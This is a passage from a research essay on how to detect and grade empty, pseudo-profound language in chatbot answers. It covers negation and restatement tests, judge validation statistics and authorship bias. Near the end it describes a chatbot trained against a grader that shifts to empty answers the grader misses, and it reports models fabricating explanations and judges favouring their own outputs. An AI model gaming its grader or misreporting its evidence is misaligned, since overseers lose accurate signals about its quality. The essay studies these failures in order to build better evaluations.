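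A sentence can be as plausible as its negation without being empty, though. "The number of people asleep in Norway right now is even" is clear, and its negation is just as plausible. Cohen discusses a related example from David Miller, the claim that people think about sex far more today than they did a century ago. Cohen counts this claim as bullshit because it is hopelessly speculative, not because it is unclear, and says the negation test doesn't apply to it.

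A grader can avoid this mistake by asking whether the statement and its negation could both be true. Someone who doesn't know how many Norwegians are asleep still knows that the number can't be both even and odd, but many readers would accept both the line about silence and its negation. The same question exposes deepities, because a reader can agree that sleeplessness is all in the mind, and also that it isn't, by changing what "all in the mind" means.

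The test misses platitudes. "When we sleep badly, we feel tired" becomes obviously false when negated, so it passes. Some pseudo-profound lines may also pass because of their tone, since a reader could reject "True rest does not begin within" merely because it is discouraging. Cohen offers failing the test only as a sufficient condition for unclarity, so a text that passes may still be unclear.

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the same content appears in affirmative and negated forms, language models tend to classify the negated version as a hallucination. An LLM judge might therefore mark down the negated line about silence because it contains the word "not", which would let the original pass the test.

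Models may fail to make the change. In examples from *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), Llama-2-7B refused to remove a negation because the result would be untrue, and ChatGPT, asked to remove one, only changed "can't" to "cannot". Llama-2-7B is long out of date and current models may do better, but a developer who automates the test should check the edited sentences.

### Swapping the nouns

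In this test, someone replaces a sentence's key nouns with others that fit the grammar, and a reader says what would change if the new sentence were true instead of the old one. For example, if chamomile kept people awake, poor sleepers should avoid it in the evening. It is much harder to say what would change if sleep were a conversation between the heart and its shadow.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues moved words between pseudo-profound sentences and found that models rated the sentences no differently afterwards. They didn't do this with the motivational quotations or the mundane statements, so we can't tell how often the test would wrongly flag a meaningful sentence as empty.

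The substitution test would wrongly flag many meaningful sentences as empty if graders asked only whether the new sentence sounds as good as the old one. "Tea can keep you awake long after you drink it" sounds as good as the caffeine sentence because it is also true. The test would also miss empty slogans that sound good only because they are familiar. "Follow your heart" sounds far better than "Follow your liver", but neither tells a user whether to take the job.

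*Decoupling Content and Expression* (2025) prompts a language model to replace a text's main points with a generic topic but keep its manner of expression. For example, a sentence about Jane spotting a lost puppy in the park becomes one about Alex noticing a tiny kitten in the garden. Another prompt simplifies a text while preserving its meaning. The paper uses such prompts to detect AI-written text but doesn't test whether they reveal empty text.

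### Restating the text and finding it again

The working definition of emptiness already relies on restating a sentence in plain words, and a grader can learn more by asking what the restatement lost. The caffeine sentence loses almost nothing when restated, and a sentence full of jargon loses only its air of expertise. If "relax before bed" replaces the line about silence, an admirer may insist that the important part is missing but be unable to say what it was.

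A matching game would make this judgment less subjective. One reader restates a passage, and a second reader, using only the restatement, tries to pick the original from five passages on the same subject. The second reader should be able to match the plain sentence about coffee to the caffeine sentence, while "relax before bed" could match any of several solemn lines about sleep.

The game would miss an empty line (a false negative) if the first reader restated it too literally. "When you sleep, you talk to your own quietness" would let the second reader identify the line about silence without clarifying what it means. The second reader should therefore also have to say what claim the restatement makes. False positives, where the game flags a meaningful line as empty, would come mainly from poems and from readers who don't know the subject.

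According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied to Cohen by asking what counts as "clear", a term Cohen declines to define, and how unclear a discourse must be before it qualifies as bullshit. This objection is a bigger problem for Cohen's definition than for the matching game, because counting correct matches doesn't require a definition of clarity, though someone still has to choose the pass mark.

Negation, noun-swapping and the matching game remain proposals for grading chatbots. None of the work above measures how accurately they separate empty answers from meaningful ones.

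### Giving the answer to someone else

Researchers have tried a version of the transfer test on model outputs, in which they keep the answer and change the question. If the answer fits a different question just as well, it probably didn't address the original one.

The person who asked a question is a poor judge of whether the answer is specific to it. Forer's students accepted identical personality profiles as descriptions of themselves, a tendency known as the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) studied this effect using fictitious AI predictions and reports that recipients found positive predictions more valid, personalised, reliable and useful. A fairer test would give each user two answers, one written for them and one for someone else with a similar question, and ask them to guess which is theirs. If the answers are generic, users will be right about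 half the time.

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues (not the "Machine Bullshit" team) ran a transfer test on GPT-4's reviews of scientific papers. They first measured how many of GPT-4's comments matched those of an individual human reviewer of the same paper. They then shuffled the reviews between papers, keeping those for *Nature* journals within the same journal and category.

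| Papers | Overlap with a human reviewer | Overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals | 30.85% | 0.43% |
| ICLR, a machine learning conference | 39.23% | 3.91% |

If GPT-4 had written only generic comments, shuffling would have made no difference. The result, from a model that is now old, is good evidence that many of its comments were specific to the paper under review. It doesn't show that every comment was specific, because a review can match a human reviewer on two specific points and otherwise give advice that suits any paper. The researchers note that GPT-4 tended to recommend experiments on more datasets.

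The transfer test would wrongly flag some good general advice. "See a doctor if this goes on for more than a month" fits many questions and may be the most useful sentence in an answer. An empty answer could also pass the test if the chatbot repeats the user's details, as in "For a nurse on night shifts, sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence." Graders should delete such details before checking whether the answer fits other questions.

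*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) automates a similar idea for literature. A language model calculates how unpredictable a passage is on its own, H(X), and how unpredictable it is after the preceding text, H(X|Y). The difference shows how closely the passage depends on its context:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The paper compares 20 literary passages, 12 in Chinese and 8 in English, with rewritten versions full of formulaic expressions. The original had the larger difference in all 20 pairs.

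This consistency is impressive, but memorisation could explain some of it. If a novel was in the model's training data, the preceding pages would help it predict the original passage much more than the rewritten one. The measure also gives higher scores to repetition. If a chatbot began by repeating the user's question, those words would be very easy to predict from the question but would tell the user nothing.

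### Questioning the author

If a person says something obscure, we can ask for an example, a counterexample and a consequence. The author of the caffeine sentence could give all of these:

- **Example:** someone drinks a large coffee at four and is still awake at midnight.
- **Evidence against it:** trials in which caffeine taken in the afternoon never affected anybody's sleep.
- **Consequence:** a person who sleeps badly might benefit from having their last coffee earlier.

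A chatbot might illustrate the line about silence with a woman lying in the dark and listening to her thoughts. It would have more trouble describing a night that counted against the line. The grader should ask what would count as a counterexample rather than ask for an actual one, since a true mathematical statement has none.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a large experiment with this kind of questioning on text written by humans. A language model read reviewers' reports for the ICLR conference and asked the reviewers to make vague or generic criticisms more specific and actionable. Reviewers could revise their reports or ignore the request. The system left 2,692 reports alone because they were already well written. This matters because a questioner that objects to everything can't distinguish vague writing from specific writing.

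A human reviewer who wrote "the evaluation is weak" may remember which experiment prompted the remark. When a user asks a chatbot what it meant, the chatbot works from the text of the conversation, which another model could read just as well. Its explanation may be made up after the fact, and it deserves no more trust than another model's.

Models are good at inventing explanations. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, altered a model's input until it gave wrong answers, and found that it could still produce reasonable-sounding explanations for them. They also scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, two early large models, wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but on average their explanations scored similarly for how well they supported the answer given. Within each model, explanations for right and wrong answers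 also had similar scores. A model's convincing explanation of a statement therefore doesn't show that the statement meant anything.

Independent explanations are harder to fake. A grader could ask several people and different models for examples of the sentence's claim, without letting them see one another's work. Their examples needn't match, because a clear claim has many. Each explainer should then sort everyone's examples into those that support the claim, those that count against it and those that have no bearing on it. People who understand the caffeine sentence should sort them in much the same way.

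Models trained on similar text might agree for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning. To check this, the grader could generate a random sentence and run the same procedure on it. If agreement is just as high for the random sentence, agreement on the original isn't evidence of meaning. Even with this check, the procedure would wrongly flag a difficult claim as empty if only one explainer interpreted it correctly. This procedure is also a proposal, and would probably be expensive to run.

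### Does the text help a reader answer questions?

Instead of asking what a text means, a grader can test what readers are able to do after reading it. Suppose a reader sees four possible effects of drinking a very large coffee eight hours before bed, one of which is correct. The gain from reading a text is

gain = log₂ p(answer | question, text) − log₂ p(answer | question)

where p is the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. If the caffeine sentence raises it from 0.25 to 0.5, the gain is one bit. If the line about silence leaves it at 0.25, the gain is zero. A text that lowers it from 0.25 to 0.125 has a gain of −1 bit, which is what we would want for misleading text.

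The idea comes from research on usable information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider encrypted messages about an opponent's plans. According to standard information theory, the messages contain a great deal of information about the plans, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For a reader who can't, they are useless. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much a text improves the predictions of a particular class of readers, called V:

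usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V can achieve on the answer Y, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing the text X. The difference can't be negative, because the theory allows every predictor to ignore the text, but the value for an individual case can be. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the single-case version, explains that a negative value means the model would have done better without the text.

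This theory helps separate difficult texts from empty ones. A paragraph of algebraic topology may give a mathematician a lot of usable information and a layperson none. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, and a good plain-language version of the paragraph could do the same for the layperson. Rewriting the line about silence should not increase its usable information for any group of readers unless the rewriter adds content.

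The result depends on the questions, though. A useful text will score zero if the questions are about something else, and so will a good message of condolence. An empty text might get a positive score by hinting at the answer. "Caffeine asks the night a question that sleep cannot answer" has no definite meaning, but a reader might correctly guess from it that caffeine is bad for sleep. A grader should write the questions before seeing the text and include some that can't be answered from the text's mood.

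### REV and explanations that only restate the answer

Chen and colleagues use this kind of measurement to score explanations. One of their questions asks where to keep mushrooms fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". The explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" merely joins the question to the answer. Chen and colleagues call such explanations vacuous, and measure how much a proposed explanation adds to one:

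REV = log p(answer | explanation, vacuous version) − log p(answer | vacuous version)

A positive score means the explanation supplies new information in support of the answer. Zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it doesn't support the answer. The probabilities come from two trained copies of T5 Large, an older Google model, so REV measures usefulness to a program rather than to a person.

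In the first validation, people judged four kinds of explanation, some written by humans and the rest by models, for 230 questions. REV ranked the four kinds in the same order as people did. Two earlier metrics did not, and they also gave high scores to vacuous explanations. On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, REV's results matched people's judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer about 80% of the time.

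*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in the baseline, which is that the vacuous version already gives away the answer. If the program assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.98 after reading that version, even a perfect explanation can add only log₂(1/0.98), or about 0.03 bits.

Their alternative, also called RORA, first trains a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and finds the words that model relies on. A second model rewrites those words to create altered explanations. The final scoring model learns to predict the answer without depending on the words that changed.

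The table shows scores on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. In one example, the genuine facts are that Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The two columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Explanation | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Genuine facts and "The answer is True." | 0.145 | 0.119 |
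| Question and answer joined into one sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True." | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV scored the bare answer highest and the genuine facts lowest. RORA gave both explanations with facts much higher scores than the two without. When four language models wrote the explanations, RORA ranked the models as people did, with GPT-4 first and Flan-T5 last, while REV put Flan-T5 first.

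RORA is therefore the better guide when a user wants a reason. But "The answer is True" is a good reply to someone who wants only the answer, and the simple gain formula would rightly give it a high score. Both metrics need a known answer, so neither can score advice about grief. Their validation covers explanations that repeat or reveal an answer, but not pseudo-profound ones.

*FrankenReport* (2026) scores the claims in long reports that a model writes from an outline. It uses the same kind of weight as *CORE* but replaces the trivial truths with the outline, so a claim the outline already implies gets almost no weight. This would penalise a section that merely expands its heading into a paragraph. Like *CORE*, it could also reward an obscure claim. Unlike a test with questions, the weight doesn't show whether a claim helps a reader.

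### Research ideas that people carried out

The most demanding test is to act on a text and see what happens. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with research ideas about language models. Some came from human experts and others from an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now well behind the best. The study randomly assigned the ideas to 43 experienced researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

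The table compares scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after people carried them out.

| Quality | Human ideas: before → after | Model's ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

When reviewers could read only the proposals, they rated the model's ideas significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After execution, the model's ideas had lower averages than the human ones. The study's strongest result is that scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than scores for the human ideas on every measure.

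The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. When each idea gets one average score, none of the final differences is statistically significant. Some become significant if every review counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. The ideas were all about new ways of prompting language models, so the result may not apply to other research.

Si and colleagues looked at the reviewers' comments to see why the scores fell. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work, or said that the idea would be exciting if it did. Afterwards they could see the results, the missing comparisons and the heavy computing requirements. One of the model's ideas had a grand name, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", but a reviewer who saw the experiment wrote that it showed no "marked improvements over a basic empathy prompting approach".

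Changes during execution explain little of the drop. In six of the model's proposals, the researchers carrying out the projects replaced human evaluations with automatic ones, which made the projects less convincing. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six, scores for the model's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for human ideas.

An idea that fails in an experiment is a poor one, but it has content, because it was definite enough to test. The record of changes even suggests that the model's ideas were more specific in one respect, since researchers had to fill in or change details of the prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas but only 7 times for the model's 24. The study therefore shows that people can overrate a model's ideas before anyone tries them, much as the shoppers in *RLHS* overrated a chatbot before learning what they had bought.

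The one case that resembles emptiness is missing from the results. A participant found an assigned idea so vague that they had to invent the details of the method, so Si and colleagues ended that project. This was right for their purposes, since a successful experiment would have given the idea credit for the participant's work. A study of emptiness would need to count such cases and record what the participant had to add.

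## How should a grader for empty language be built and checked?

Anyone who builds a grader for empty language has to check its verdicts against human labels, but people often disagree about which answers are empty. In "Machine Bullshit", Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to label chatbot answers and found only slight agreement. Their study shows that matching the human majority can prove little about a grader.

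### How well did 1,200 people agree?

Liang and colleagues had people judge chatbot answers to 30 BullshitEval scenarios. For each answer and each of the paper's four faults, ten people read a definition of the fault and judged whether the answer had it. Each person made only one of the 1,200 judgments, so nobody saw enough answers to develop a consistent standard.

Krippendorff's α compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

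α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose half the labels are "empty", so that two labels picked at random differ about 50% of the time. If the ten raters split 7 to 3 on every answer, 21 of the 45 pairs of raters (47%) disagree about each one, and α is only about 0.07. If they split 8 to 2, 16 pairs disagree and α is about 0.29. For comparison, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) reports an α of 0.585 for its own labelling and says this is commonly regarded as decent.

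Liang and colleagues then compared their AI judge with the majority of each group of ten, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For empty rhetoric, the judge matched the majority on 21 of the 30 answers (70%). The reported κ of 0.41 implies about 49% agreement by chance, since (0.70 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.41.

| Fault | α among raters | Judge's matches with the majority | κ |
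|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.18 | 21 of 30 | 0.41 |
| Paltering | 0.11 | 21 of 30 | 0.39 |
| Unverified claims | 0.18 | 27 of 30 | 0.80 |
| Weasel words | 0.03 | 25 of 30 | 0.21 |

The last row has the lowest κ despite its 25 matches because nearly all the answers got the same label, so two raters who ignored the text could still match about 79% of the time. *Frankentext* (2025) gives the same explanation for low scores in its own data. Anyone reporting a grader's accuracy should therefore also report how common each label was.

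Thirty answers is also a very small sample. With 21 matches, the judge's true rate of agreement on empty rhetoric could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 83%. All 30 answers came from BullshitEval, so the study doesn't show how accurate the judge was on the shopping conversations, where the rates of all four faults rose most.

### What can a weak majority show?

Liang and colleagues counted a 5–5 tie among ten raters as "present", so the raters will produce a label even if they are all guessing. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a certain answer empty. A random group of ten would label it empty 37% of the time. If 60% would call it empty, a group of ten would label it "not empty" 17% of the time. When a judge disagrees with the majority about such an answer, the disagreement may only reflect which raters happened to be chosen.

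A judge's agreement with a weak majority of raters doesn't show that an answer is empty, because the majority may be reacting to something other than emptiness. If most raters object to flowery words rather than missing claims, a judge that also objects to flowery words will match the majority perfectly.

When at least eight of the ten raters agreed, the judge matched them every time, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many answers this covers. If the raters had tossed coins, eight or more would still have agreed on about 11% of the answers, or three in 30. If the raters agreed this strongly on ten answers, a judge that is wrong a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. The answers they agreed on were presumably also the most obvious cases, whereas pseudo-profound language is hard to recognise.

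In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before saying whether they agreed. For empty rhetoric, 96% of individual responses agreed with the judge, and the majority agreed in all 30 scenarios. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the verdict first probably influenced people. The gap between this 96% and the 70% in the main study suggests that the influence was large, but the comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions. Raters who check a grader should record their own judgment before seeing its verdict.

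We can't expect a grader to match people much better than they match one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and found that language models agreed with people more when people agreed among themselves. It recommends checking whether the text and the labelling rule produce a stable label, as well as whether the model reproduces the human label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that some texts have more than one correct rating, so using a single "right" label can make a good judge look bad.

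Clearer instructions might reduce some of the disagreement. In the pilot of Shaib and colleagues' "slop" study, five copy-editors disagreed mostly about terminology and labelling strategy, not about which passages were at fault. This is a reason to ask raters for something more specific than a verdict.

### A grading procedure

The prompt that Liang and colleagues gave their judge explains empty rhetoric in one sentence and doesn't ask for a quotation or a restatement. A better prompt would turn the working definition of emptiness into four steps, which people and language models could both follow:

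1. **Quote the passage.** Two graders can then see whether they are objecting to the same words.
2. **State its claim in plain words.** If the grader can't, it writes "no claim", or "can't tell" if the subject may simply be beyond it.
3. **Mark the claim** as absent, trivial, ambiguous or substantive.
4. **Score the whole answer** from these marks.

The grader should mark a sentence "ambiguous" only if it is a deepity, such as "Sleeplessness is all in the mind", and should write down both the trivial reading and the false one. It should mark an ordinary sentence with two sensible readings as substantive.

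The grader always judges a claim as a reply to the user's question. It marks an irrelevant claim, like the remark about dolphins, as absent, unless the passage is only a digression from good advice.

A passage counts as empty if it seems to offer insight but makes no claim, or only a trivial or ambiguous one. The table gives a possible scale, illustrated with invented answers to "How can I sleep better?"

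| Score | Rule | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No substantive claim | "Sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence. Honour the rhythm that already lives within you, and rest will unfold." |
| 1 | Some substance, but empty passages take up at least half the words | "True rest begins within. The night belongs to everyone, yet each person meets it alone. Get up at the same time every day." |
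| 2 | Empty passages take up less than half the words | "Get up at the same time every day, including weekends. Keep your bedroom cool and dark. True rest begins within." |
| 3 | No empty passages | "Get up at the same time every day, including weekends. Keep your bedroom cool and dark." |

An answer can score a 3 and still be false or vague. "Eating a pear at noon doubles deep sleep" would get a 3, and a fact-checker would have to reject it. "Changing some of your evening habits may help" would also get a 3 because it makes a small claim, and a separate score could record its vagueness. If the user asked for comfort or a poem, the grader should write "doesn't apply" instead of a score.

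A language model should write its restatement before it chooses a mark, because one written afterwards could only justify the mark. The prompt should include worked examples in several styles, since worked examples helped GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment.

A model might still invent a sensible claim for an empty sentence, so another grader should restate the passage independently. If the two restatements differ widely, a person should grade the passage.

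### Discrimination and bias

Suppose grader A flags 80% of empty answers and 20% of meaningful ones, while grader B flags 95% of empty answers and 50% of meaningful ones. Grader B catches more empty answers, but perhaps only because it flags more answers overall.

Signal detection theory can separate these possibilities. It assumes that each answer gives the grader some impression of emptiness, and that the grader says "empty" when the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion. Empty answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the simplest version treats the impressions from each group as a bell curve and measures how far apart the two curves are:

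d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Hits are empty answers that the grader flags, and false alarms are meaningful answers that it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A grader that can't distinguish the groups has a d′ of 0. A common measure of bias is

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

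where 0 means no bias and a negative number means a tendency to say "empty".

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Second grader | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The two graders distinguish empty answers from others almost equally well. If developers raised the second grader's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to 20%, it would flag 79% of empty answers, almost the same share as the first.

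Pennycook and colleagues' sensitivity score makes a similar separation by subtracting one average rating from another. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* warns that such difference scores have inherent scaling problems. The formula for d′ avoids averaging ratings, but it assumes that both bell curves have the same spread.

Even an unbiased grader can produce mostly false alarms when empty answers are rare. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's 2,000 answers are empty. The first grader flags 80 of the 100 empty answers and 380 of the 1,900 meaningful ones, so only about 17% of its 460 flags are right. The second grader flags 95 empty answers and 950 meaningful ones, so about 9% of its flags are right. If half the answers in the test set were empty, 80% of the first grader's flags would be right, which would give developers far too much confidence in it.

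Raising the first grader's threshold until it flags only 2% of meaningful answers would make about half of its flags right, but it would miss nearly two-thirds of the empty answers. The better threshold depends on how developers use the flags. If people read every flagged answer, the original threshold is useful, because they can find 80 of the 100 empty answers by reading 460 answers instead of 2,000. But if developers automatically penalise every flagged answer in training, they would penalise almost five meaningful answers for each empty one at that threshold.

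### What should the test set contain?

A grader can get a high d′ from style alone if all the empty texts in the test sound grand and all the meaningful ones sound plain. The test set should therefore pair each empty text with a meaningful one of the same length and style. The table gives invented answers to the usual question about sleep.

| Style | Makes a claim | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Grand | "The coffee you drink at dusk still burns in you at midnight." | "The silence you drink at dusk still burns in you at midnight." |
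| Plain | "Late coffee can keep you awake." | "Bad sleep can make you tired." |

The grand sentences differ by one word, and the plain ones both have six words. A grader that flags every grand sentence would flag half of the empty sentences and half of the meaningful ones, so its d′ would be 0. If the test contained only the grand empty sentence and the plain meaningful one, the same grader would get a perfect score.

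Raters need to confirm the labels on such pairs, because someone may find a claim in the line about drinking silence. Even published research can contain labeling mistakes. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views* describes one set of comparison sentences as "mundane" but gives "A wet person does not fear the rain" as an example, which Pennycook and colleagues classed as a motivational quotation. The "mundane" set had an average profundity rating of 3.16, against 2.66 for the pseudo-profound sentences. In Pennycook and colleagues' research, motivational quotations received ratings close to 3.16 and mundane statements received far lower ones, so the labels were probably mixed up.

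The test also needs difficult passages of real philosophy, such as Kant's line "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." It sounds as solemn as any randomly generated sentence, but someone who knows Kant can restate its meaning in plain words: thinking needs something from experience to be about, and we can't learn anything from experience until we apply concepts to it. Most of the passages should be obscure or new, because a language model has probably been trained on many explanations of a line this famous.

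Poems can test whether the grader takes the request into account. The same four lines of verse could be used as a reply to both "Write me a poem about lying awake" and "How can I sleep better?" The grader should mark the first reply "doesn't apply" and check the second for a claim. If it gives both the same score, it is probably not using the request.

The questions should come from several domains, such as health, business, science, relationships and religion, with separate results for each, because raters may agree well in one domain and badly in another. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), α for one kind of evaluative language ranged from −0.02 to 0.45. Annotators agreed moderately on philosophy but not at all on psychology, the domain closest to many of the questions that invite pseudo-profound answers.

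### Who should label it?

At least three experts in a text's subject should label it, such as philosophers for philosophy and doctors for medical advice. They should practise on other texts first.

*Tiny Moves* (2026) checks an AI judge against experts on a different task, but some of its rules are useful here. Its human raters received the same prompt as the judge and couldn't see one another's labels or the judge's. The paper counted an error as present only if both raters independently flagged it. It used Krippendorff's α because that measure, unlike some others, extends naturally to more than two raters.

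Developers could label a text "empty" only if every expert independently marks it empty, and "meaningful" only if every expert gives much the same substantive restatement. They should report the remaining texts separately as contested. Leaving these out would make the grader look better than it is, but forcing a label on them would penalize the grader for the experts' disagreement.

Language models can't yet take the experts' place. *Literary Language Mashup* (Aleman Manzanarez, Monroy and colleagues, 2026) compared model judgments of short fiction with those of five literature professors and sixteen enthusiasts. Agreement stayed below an α of 0.66, and the paper concludes that the models can offer a useful first impression but can't replace human judges. The raters assessed literary quality, so the result for emptiness could differ.

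### Why hide who wrote the text?

Being told who wrote a text can change how a person or model judges it. In Haverals and Martin (2025), *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, 556 people and 13 language models compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, with GPT-4's versions. They chose the passage that better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the authorship labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the researchers swapped them. The models' rate rose from 29.8% to 64.1%, a change two and a half times as large.

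One of the styles forbids the letter "e", a rule anyone can check. GPT-4's passage broke it nine times. The models still chose that passage in 63.9% of runs when the label named a human author, compared with 28.9% when it named GPT-4. One model justified its choice by claiming that the passage contained no "e". People chose the faulty passage less often when they thought a human had written it, though only about 30 people saw each version. The models are old, but the example shows why a grader should have to quote its evidence.

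The direction of the effect depends on the label. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) collected 3,600 questionnaires from four models about three Italian stories. The models rated the same story lower when they were told that an AI had written it alone. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models rate selections of story ideas, which contained no prose that could reveal their source. The models were told that each selection was either their own or another language model's. All ten gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made them.

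A document's filename can change the score a model gives it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document_from_Claude.md". The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points, but the effects on single documents were larger. When the filename contained Claude's name instead of a rival's, Claude scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher and a book extract 0.56 points lower.

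If a label added the same amount to every score, developers could correct for it by moving the threshold. An effect that varies between documents is worse, because it makes the grader less able to tell documents apart. None of these four studies had graders judge whether a text was empty, so the size of the effect on that judgment is unknown.

Hiding authorship takes little effort, and Popov recommends scrambling any metadata before the assessment. Developers should also remove names and signatures from the text and use neutral filenames. These steps don't hide the style, though. In a second study with 90 texts by language models, Popov found that GPT and Gemini scored their own family's unlabelled texts higher than expected, by 0.34 and 0.55 points, while Claude scored its own family's lower. Grading a chatbot's answers with models from several companies is therefore safer.

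### What happens when a model trains against the grader?

A grader that passes all these tests may still fail once developers use it in training. The tests measure its errors on texts that nobody wrote to exploit those errors. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including any empty answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 2,000 answers are empty, and the first grader misses 20 of them. Suppose all 20 contain an exact number, as in "For 7.5 hours a night, sleep is a conversation between the self and its silence." If developers penalise flagged answers, the chatbot may stop writing the kind of empty answer that the grader catches and write more of the kind it misses, say 60 instead of 20. The grader would then catch none of the chatbot's empty answers, and developers who relied on it would think they had solved the problem. The grader would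 still catch 80% of the empty answers in the original test set, because neither the grader nor the test set has changed.

These numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect with human reviewers, who accepted far more wrong answers from models trained to win approval. A model trained against the four-step procedure could learn to add a restatement to its own claims, as in "True rest begins within, which simply means that your inner state governs your nights." A careless grader might copy the second half and mark the claim substantive.

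A second AI grader may miss the same answers as the first. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, with a κ of 0.60. Their agreement with a professional team of human annotators was only 0.21. The team and another human rater agreed at 0.17, so the human labels weren't a reliable standard. But the result shows that two models can agree with each other for reasons that people don't share.

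Developers should therefore have experts regularly read a random sample of new answers that the grader didn't flag during training. The experts shouldn't know which version of the chatbot wrote each answer. In the example, a sample of 500 unflagged answers would contain six or seven empty ones before training and about 19 afterwards, even though the grader's own reports would show an improvement over the same period.

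The experts should also read some flagged answers, because the false-alarm rate can change too. Mixing in a few answers from earlier rounds would show whether the experts had become stricter or more lenient. When the experts find a new kind of empty answer, developers should add examples to the test set and retest the grader before continuing to train on its scores.

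## Can training reduce empty language without penalising real depth?

If a reward model scores vague answers too highly, developers can train it on more comparisons in which the vague answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this, and it brought their four reward models much closer to people's choices on vagueness and jargon. They don't report using the retrained reward models to train a chatbot, so we don't know from their results whether doing so would improve a chatbot's writing.

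### Adding comparisons that vague answers lose

The method, counterfactual data augmentation, starts from the Skywork comparisons already used to train the reward models. The researchers used GPT-4o to find pairs in which neither answer was vague, then to rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague. They left the chosen answer unchanged.

For example, suppose raters preferred "Finish your coffee by mid-morning" to "Drink warm milk at nine". The new pair would keep the coffee advice as the winner and replace the loser with "A range of dietary and evening habits may play a role." The researchers made 1,000 such pairs for vagueness and trained the reward models further on them. For jargon, they made 750 pairs and added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data wouldn't differ too much from real conversations.

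The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

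Averaged over the five features, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. But miscalibration on vagueness had started above 50%, and after training the models still disagreed with the human majority on more than a quarter of the pairs. The models needed no correction for structure and sycophancy, because they already chose those answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often.

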